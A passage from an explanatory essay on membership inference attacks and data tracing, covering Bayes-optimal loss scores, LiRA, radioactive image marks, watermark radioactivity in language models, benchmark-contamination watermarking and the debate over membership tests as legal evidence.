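Now take an example z and suppose the attacker knows all the other training examples. Let p(θ) be the distribution of parameters after training on those others alone. Adding z to the training set multiplies each probability by exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T), where ℓ(θ, z) is the loss on z, and then rescales everything so that the total is 1. For the parameters that the attacker has in front of her, this gives

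P(θ | trained on z) / P(θ | not trained on z) = exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T) / ∫ exp(−ℓ(t, z)/T) p(t) dt.

The factor p(θ) has cancelled, so the given parameters now matter only through their loss on z. The logarithm of the ratio is the optimal score:

s = (τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z))/T, with τ(z) = −T ln ∫ exp(−ℓ(t, z)/T) p(t) dt.

The quantity τ(z) is the typical loss on z among models that never trained on it, with extra weight on the lower losses. If z had an even prior chance of being in the training set, the probability that it was there is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). An attacker who does not know the other training examples averages this probability over the possible sets of them, which gives the paper's Theorem 2.

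Suppose T is 0.1 and a photo has a loss of 0.01. If models that never trained on it typically have a loss of 0.51, then s = 5 and the probability of membership is 99.3%. If the photo is easy and those models typically have a loss of 0.02, then s = 0.1 and the probability is only 52.5%, so the same low loss is almost no evidence of membership.

An attacker who can work out τ(z) therefore gains nothing from the parameters beyond the loss. But τ(z) cannot be computed exactly, and the parameters may still help an attacker who uses a practical approximation. One test in the same paper compared the target's parameters with those of a model trained without z, and checked whether the difference was in the direction that training on z would have moved them. With 400 images and a simple two-class model, this test was right 57.0% of the time, against 54.4% for a loss threshold. The test does not work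 for neural networks, because two networks can compute the same function with very different parameters.

In *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (2024), Suri, Zhang and Evans reject the assumption about the random draw. It suits a training method that adds carefully scaled noise and shrinks its steps toward zero. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which developers normally use to train on one batch at a time, takes steps of substantial size and stops after a finite number of them. They use recent results about its behavior near a minimum of the loss to derive a different distribution, which also depends on the gradient and on how sharply the loss curves around the minimum. The optimal score then includes how far training on z would move the parameters, and how closely that movement aligns with the direction in which the other training data would move them. Computing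 either quantity requires white-box access.

They turned this score into a test, the Inverse Hessian Attack, and compared it with LiRA, a leading black-box test that relies on shadow models. On a dataset of shopping records, the new test had an AUC of 0.703, compared with 0.644 for LiRA. It detected 7.5% of the training records, compared with 1.0% for LiRA, when false alarms were limited to 0.1% of the records outside the training set. The two tests performed similarly on images, with LiRA ahead on one of the two datasets.

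The new test has a large advantage, however, because it assumes that the attacker knows every training record except the one in question. When Suri and colleagues gave a black-box test the same knowledge on a smaller set of shopping records, it reached an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.791 for theirs, so the parameters did seem to help. Their experiments used very small networks, and their theory makes simplifying assumptions of its own, for example that removing one record leaves the curvature unchanged. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how well the best possible black-box test would do. Because of their objection, the general claim that black-box access is enough no longer holds, but the objection does not show how much an attacker on a large image classifier would gain from the parameters.

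### One threshold or many

In the 2019 paper, the researchers tried two approximations of τ(z) on neural networks. One uses a single threshold for all images, which is the loss-threshold test of 2018. The other gives each image its own threshold, because some images are easier to classify than others. For CIFAR-10, they trained 30 shadow models, each on a random half of 30,000 images. About 15 models had therefore trained on any given image, and that image's threshold was the loss that best separated those models from the rest.

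The single threshold was right 77.1% of the time and the individual thresholds 77.6%. The 2019 paper quotes the 73.9% that Shokri and colleagues had reported for their shadow-model attack. The individual thresholds gained only half a point over the single one despite needing much more training, and the comparison slightly favored them because the researchers had fitted them to the same images they were testing. Sablayrolles and colleagues used only the single threshold on Imagenet.

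Average accuracy turned out to be a poor basis for that choice. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while the other is right about any given person 50.05% of the time. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously violates anyone's privacy. Carlini and colleagues therefore measure how many training examples a test detects while falsely flagging very few held-out examples, such as 0.1%.

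The single loss threshold fails by this standard. On a CIFAR-10 network with 92% test accuracy, it classified about 60% of images correctly. But only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss were training images, though these should have been the clearest members. None of the 1% with the highest loss were training images. A high loss is therefore good evidence that an image is new to the network, but a low loss may just mean that the image is easy to classify.

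LiRA, a test by Carlini and colleagues, also trains shadow models with and without each image. It rescales the models' confidence in the correct class to roughly follow a bell curve, fits one curve to each group of models, and calculates which curve better matches the target model's confidence. Carlini and colleagues name the 2019 test with individual thresholds as LiRA's most direct influence.

| Test | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, detected at 0.1% false alarms | CIFAR-100, accuracy | CIFAR-100, detected at 0.1% false alarms |
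|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models (Shokri and colleagues) | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Individual thresholds (2019) | 56.3% | 1.7% | 69.1% | 7.4% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The individual thresholds had lower average accuracy than the single threshold used here, but they found training images that it missed. The 2018 Imagenet results include only average accuracy, so readers cannot tell from them whether an attacker could have identified any particular training image with confidence.

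The theorem has remained useful despite the criticism of its assumption. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (Lassila, Östman and colleagues, 2025) used it to build a test called BASE, which estimates the typical loss with shadow models. BASE matched or beat LiRA and a newer test, RMIA, with much less computation. At one setting of RMIA, BASE and RMIA rank examples identically, which gives RMIA a theoretical justification it had lacked.

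Bai and colleagues found that LiRA was the strongest test for fine-tuned networks in most cases. The Inverse Hessian Attack did better on PatchCamelyon, a two-class set of medical images, when there were many training images per class. Bai and colleagues link the attack's unusual results to its access to the rest of the training set, and conclude that no single test finds all the leaks.

### Does augmentation protect privacy?

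The 2018 preprint concluded from the fall in accuracy that data augmentation is "an effective privacy-preserving method". Later experiments support the direction of the effect. Carlini and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with mirroring, shifts and blanked-out patches and found that stronger augmentation made the networks harder to attack.

But the protection is only partial. The CIFAR-10 network on which LiRA detected 8.4% of the training images was trained with augmentation. An attacker can exploit augmentation by querying the altered copies that the network may have been trained on. With the original image alone, LiRA detected 5.6% of training images at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Adding the mirrored copy raised this to 7.5%, and using 18 mirrored and shifted versions raised it to 8.4%. Bai and colleagues found that querying altered copies added almost nothing on networks with only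 the last layer retrained.

Augmentation weakened the 2018 tests by shrinking the accuracy gap, but a smaller gap doesn't guarantee safety either. Overfitted networks are generally more vulnerable, yet Carlini and colleagues found one network that was 100 times as vulnerable as another with an identical gap. Some images are also more exposed than others. When the researchers added unusual pictures, such as mislabeled images, to a CIFAR-10 training set, these were much easier to detect than the ordinary ones.

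## Radioactive data in 2020 and the tracing of training data since

Two years after the preprint, its four authors concluded that tests of this kind gave too weak a guarantee. In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) argued against passive techniques, which examine a finished model without any preparation of the data, and counted their own 2019 paper among them. They wrote that these tests were likely to confuse datasets with similar statistics and gave no level of significance for a verdict of "member". They wanted p-values far below 0.1%. They proposed an active technique, in which the owner alters the images slightly before release so that a model trained on them carries a recognizable mark.

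The complaint about significance applies to tests on single images, but not to the 2018 leakage test, which did produce p-values. The 2020 paper cites the 2019 paper and not the preprint, so any direct link between the preprint and radioactive data is an inference. The best evidence for such a link is a technical step that both use. In an appendix to the preprint, Sablayrolles and colleagues had to compare the internal features of their shadow models with those of the target. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order or on a different scale, so the 17th unit of one need not correspond to the 17th unit of the other. They therefore fitted a regression that mapped one network's features to the other's. The 2020 method uses the same kind of regression for the same stated reason.

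### How the mark works

A classifier such as ResNet-18 first turns an image into a list of d numbers, called the image's features. It also has a class vector of d numbers for each class, and it scores a class by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. An image scores highly for "dog" when its features point in roughly the same direction as the dog vector.

The owner of the images starts with a trained network of her own and draws a random direction u for each class. She then adjusts the pixels of each image so that its features move along the direction for its class. The calculation resembles training, except that it changes the pixels and leaves the network's parameters alone. If x is the original image, x̃ the marked one and φ the features, she minimizes

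−(φ(x̃) − φ(x))·u + λ₁‖x̃ − x‖ + λ₂‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖.

The first term rewards movement along u, and the other two keep the pixels and the features close to the original. The method also caps the change to any pixel, and it averages over random crops so that the mark survives augmentation. At the image quality the researchers report (a signal-to-noise ratio of 42 decibels), pixel values typically change by about 2 on a color scale from 0 to 255.

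The labels stay correct, so nobody can remove the mark by relabelling the images. The radioactive mark shifts the features of all the marked dog photos in the same direction. That direction becomes a weak clue for "dog", so training turns the network's dog vector slightly towards it. An ordinary invisible watermark would leave no usable trace, because networks don't learn patterns that are no help with classification.

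To test a suspect model, the owner uses unmarked images to fit the regression between the model's features and those of her own network. She then maps the model's class vectors into her network's feature space and measures the cosine between each vector and the direction she drew for that class. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

She doesn't need a second model, trained without her images, to know what cosine to expect from an innocent one. If the suspect model never used the marked images, its class vectors have no connection with directions that she drew at random. Whatever the vectors are, the cosine then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. With 512 features that is about 0.044, so a cosine of 0.1 would be 2.3 standard deviations above the mean and would occur by chance about 1.2% of the time. In general, the probability of a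 cosine of at least τ, for positive τ, is

p = ½ [1 − I(τ²; ½, (d − 1)/2)],

where I is the regularized incomplete beta function. The formula printed in the paper is the I term alone, which is the probability of a cosine between −τ and τ.

Fisher's method combines the p-values of the k classes into one number,

Z = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_k),

which follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom if the data was unmarked. Suppose that each of Imagenet's 1,000 classes has a p-value of 0.3, which would not look suspicious in any one of them. Z is then about 2,408, whereas unmarked data would give about 2,000 with a standard deviation of 63. The combined p-value is below one in a billion.

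### Results on Imagenet

Sablayrolles and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to mark part of the Imagenet training set, then trained new networks from scratch with standard augmentation. When they marked 1% of the images, or about 13 per class, they detected the mark in a new ResNet-18 with a p-value of about 10⁻⁴. The network's accuracy changed by no more than the normal variation between training runs. As a check, they tested two public networks trained without marked images and got p-values of 15% and 51%, neither of which is significant.

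They also trained other architectures on the same marked images. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so −3 means 0.001.

| Network tested | 1% marked | 2% marked | 5% marked | 10% marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −6.9 | −12.3 | −50.2 | −131.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | −5.39 | −11.63 | −41.24 | −138.36 |
| VGG-16 | −2.14 | −4.49 | −13.01 | −33.28 |
| Copy of a marked ResNet-18, trained on its outputs | −1.58 | −3.07 | −13.60 | −34.22 |

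The abstract reports p-values below 10⁻⁴ with 1% of the data marked and lists VGG-16 among the architectures. This is wrong for VGG-16, whose p-value was about 0.007 at 1% and fell below 10⁻⁴ only at 2%. The researchers suggest that larger networks learn the mark more strongly because they overfit more. But VGG-16 has about twelve times as many parameters as ResNet-18 and carried a weaker mark at 2%, so size alone can't explain how strongly a network learns the mark.

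The main test needs white-box access. An owner who sees only the model's outputs can compare the model's loss on marked and unmarked versions of the same images, but this worked only when about 20% or more of the training set was marked. With smaller shares, the model had a lower loss on the unmarked versions. If the model returns all its class probabilities, the owner can get a better test by training a copy to imitate them (distillation) and examining the copy's class vectors. This gave a p-value below 0.001 when 2% of the images were marked (last row of the table).

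Data augmentation, which had weakened the 2018 membership tests, strengthened the mark in networks trained from scratch. For a ResNet-18 with 2% of its training images marked, the logarithm of the p-value was −1.64 with a fixed central crop and −12.63 with random crops. The researchers hypothesize that random crops make the images more varied while preserving their shift in the marked direction. Membership tests rely on what a network has learned about a single picture, whereas many pictures share the mark, so the network learns it as it would any common feature, such as the shape of a dog's ear. When the researchers kept the lower layers fixed and retrained only the last one, random crops weakened the mark, although it was still unmistakable, with a logarithm of −38 when 1% of the images were marked.

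Because the mark is a shared pattern, finding it shows that a model used marked data but not which pictures it used. The method also can't help with photographs already online, and a photographer with a few hundred pictures would rarely supply 1% of a large training set. When the researchers marked Places205, a collection of scene photographs, using a network trained on Imagenet, they had to mark 10% of the images to get a p-value below 0.001. They also assumed that the trainer doesn't try to find the mark. They acknowledged that analyzing the feature space would probably reveal the mark's direction, and called the method a proof of concept.

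### Watermarked text

The same idea works for text, which may already carry a mark because some developers watermark the output of language models to make machine-written text recognizable. In one common scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens (words or parts of words) determine a "green list" of tokens, and the model becomes somewhat more likely to choose its next token from that list. Anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens in a passage, because watermarked text contains more of them than chance predicts.

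In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues tested whether the excess of green tokens carries over to a second model trained on the watermarked text. Douze was a co-author, and the paper credits the term "radioactivity" to the 2020 work. The researchers had one Llama model write 100,000 instructions with answers and used them to fine-tune another, varying the share of watermarked text. They then fed watermarked text to the second model and checked whether the tokens it predicted were green more often than expected by chance.

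With their settings, a quarter of all tokens were green at any point. Over 225,000 predictions, the green share of an unaffected model would vary by about 0.09 percentage points, so a share of 25.4% gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁵. The researchers reached p-values below 10⁻⁵ with 5% of the fine-tuning text watermarked, even when they tested with different watermarked text from the same source. Without access to the model's internal predictions, they needed about 10%. If they had the exact texts used in training, 1% was enough with or without that access.

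These p-values are valid only if the test avoids counting the same evidence twice. A model that receives a watermarked prompt may repeat phrases from it, including green tokens. When Sander and colleagues left such repetitions in, models that had never trained on watermarked text got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ in the test that used only generated text. Excluding the repetitions raised the average to 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

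A trainer can weaken the trace, but removing it may be hard. A second round of fine-tuning on text written by people raised the logarithm of the p-value from −15 to −8, which is still strong evidence of the trace.

### Marking benchmarks

The 2018 preprint tried to detect leaked validation images after the fact. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) instead proposed watermarking a benchmark before its release. The publisher has a language model rephrase every question with a watermark, using a separate key for each benchmark, and releases only the rephrased version.

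To test this, the researchers trained models with a billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, and inserted three watermarked benchmarks into the training data a known number of times. They also measured how much this leak raised the models' score on each benchmark, using a prompt worded differently from the one in training. For MMLU, they used a sample of 5,000 questions.

| Times in training data | ARC-Easy: log₁₀ p | ARC-Easy: score gain (points) | ARC-Challenge: log₁₀ p | ARC-Challenge: score gain (points) | MMLU: log₁₀ p | MMLU: score gain (points) |
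|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | −3.0 | 4.3 | −1.2 | 3.1 | −5.7 | 5.1 |
| 8 | −5.5 | 9.5 | −4.5 | 9.9 | below −12 | 10.2 |
| 16 | below −12 | 18.2 | below −12 | 24.9 | below −12 | 23.5 |

The test detected every leak that raised a score by more than about four points. It missed the smallest leak on ARC-Challenge, the shortest of the three benchmarks, where the p-value was about 0.06. Smaller models needed more repetitions to gain the same number of points, but the p-value for a given gain was similar, so it is a fairly good indicator of how much a leak inflated the score.

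Sander and colleagues describe the p-value as an upper bound on the probability that the model did not train on the benchmark. That is a mistake, because a p-value is calculated by assuming that the model did not train on it. If only one model in 10,000 had trained on a benchmark, a threshold of 0.001 would flag about ten models that had not trained on it for each one that had.

The rephrasing model and the suspect model should share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because the test can score only tokens that both use. Rephrasing spoiled some questions, and a cheat could try to evade the test by rephrasing the questions again or training only on the answers. *STAMP Your Content* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reports that the radioactivity test failed to detect benchmarks that appeared four times in a training set of 2 billion tokens. The watermark in that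 comparison was weaker than the one used for the table above, so the two results are compatible.

Researchers still develop passive tests. *Training Data Provenance Verification* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether an image classifier was trained on pictures from a particular image generator. The generator's owner trains her own classifier on its pictures, then compares the two classifiers' accuracy on further pictures from the same generator. Unless the suspect classifier's accuracy is unusually low, she concludes that it was trained on her generator's pictures. Xie and colleagues report that the test was correct more than 99% of the time.

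This test reverses the logic of the radioactive test, in which an accusation requires a result that would be very unlikely for a model not trained on the marked data. Here, failure to find a difference leads to an accusation. The significance level therefore doesn't limit false accusations, and a developer could face one simply because their classifier works well on the generator's pictures.

### The dispute over membership inference as proof

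The weakness of passive tests described in the 2020 paper became a matter of dispute as artists and publishers began to sue AI companies. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) showed that membership tests often misidentify examples as training data when they closely resemble a training example. They described a hypothetical court case in which an auditor presents such a test as evidence and the defendant discredits it by showing how often it is wrong about similar examples.

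Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) made a more general argument in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. To convince a judge, an accuser has to show that her test would rarely flag a model that had not used her data, which requires knowing how the same model would have behaved without it. Researchers in a laboratory can find out by training more models, but an outsider doesn't know a commercial model's training set and couldn't afford to retrain the model. This problem would remain however good membership tests became.

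They examined and rejected the usual substitutes. An accuser can run the test on material that the model cannot have seen, such as articles published after its training ended, but newer articles differ in subject and style. Even if the articles were perfectly similar, the comparison could give the wrong false-alarm rate for the disputed article. Suppose half of all models trained without that article have a low loss on it, while every other unseen article always has a high loss. The comparison would suggest a false-alarm rate of zero, when the true rate for this article is 50%.

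Choosing articles from just before and just after the cutoff date makes the two groups more alike. But these articles cover only a narrow period, and the developer may have collected data from their source long before the official cutoff.

Another proposal is to compare a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that was never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the published name, because publication led to reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter that would be in its training data.

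They accept three kinds of evidence. The first is a random "canary", such as a nine-digit number that a newspaper hides in the code of a web page. The newspaper later ranks all billion possible numbers by the model's loss. If the real one is among the 1,000 with the lowest loss, the chance of a false alarm is at most one in a million, because the newspaper drew its number at random and only 1,000 numbers can rank that high for any given model. The second is watermarked data, which works for a similar reason, with the secret key as the random choice. The third is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word from a short prompt. The estimate of false alarms is looser for this kind because it assumes that many continuations were about equally likely.

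For watermarks, they cite the 2024 work on text rather than *Radioactive data*. Their reasoning also applies to the 2020 method, because the owner draws the directions at random, so a model that wasn't trained on the marked data can't depend on them.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) made a controlled comparison that an outside accuser normally can't make. They repeated one 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a language model with public training data, and changed nothing in the data or its order except to insert some documents. They chose these from 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty, using a coin flip to decide which document in each pair to insert. The official model served as the version trained without the inserted documents.

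When the model had seen an inserted document once, training raised that document's likelihood more than its partner's in 85.4% of pairs. But a test that used the official model for comparison detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Groups of documents were much easier to detect, with 13 matched pairs giving an 80% chance of detecting the training at the 5% significance level. Reaching the same chance took 14 pairs when the comparison model had been trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was the public checkpoint from before this stage.

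These results support group tests, but only if the comparison is fair. The model also assigned higher probability to arXiv papers it had not trained on, because it had trained on other arXiv papers, and this increase was larger than the effect of training on a paper itself. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers with posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, none of which were in the training data, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Adding more documents would not help, because the difference between the sources doesn't average out.

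The 2018 test that needed 500 images to tell training from validation images has a milder form of the same weakness. In a dispute over a commercial model, it would rely on a comparison with unused images, which is the first substitute that Zhang, Das and colleagues reject.

The 2018 leakage test comes closer to their standard. If organizers split one pool of images at random into a validation set and a test set, the K-S p-value limits false alarms without a second model, much as a random canary does. For the 2012 Imagenet contest, whose images the preprint used, the organizers released a random 50,000 of 150,000 photographs as the validation set and kept the rest for testing. The publisher of a new benchmark could likewise withhold a random half of the questions, though web pages discussing the published half could still make it more familiar to a model that had never trained on the benchmark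 itself.
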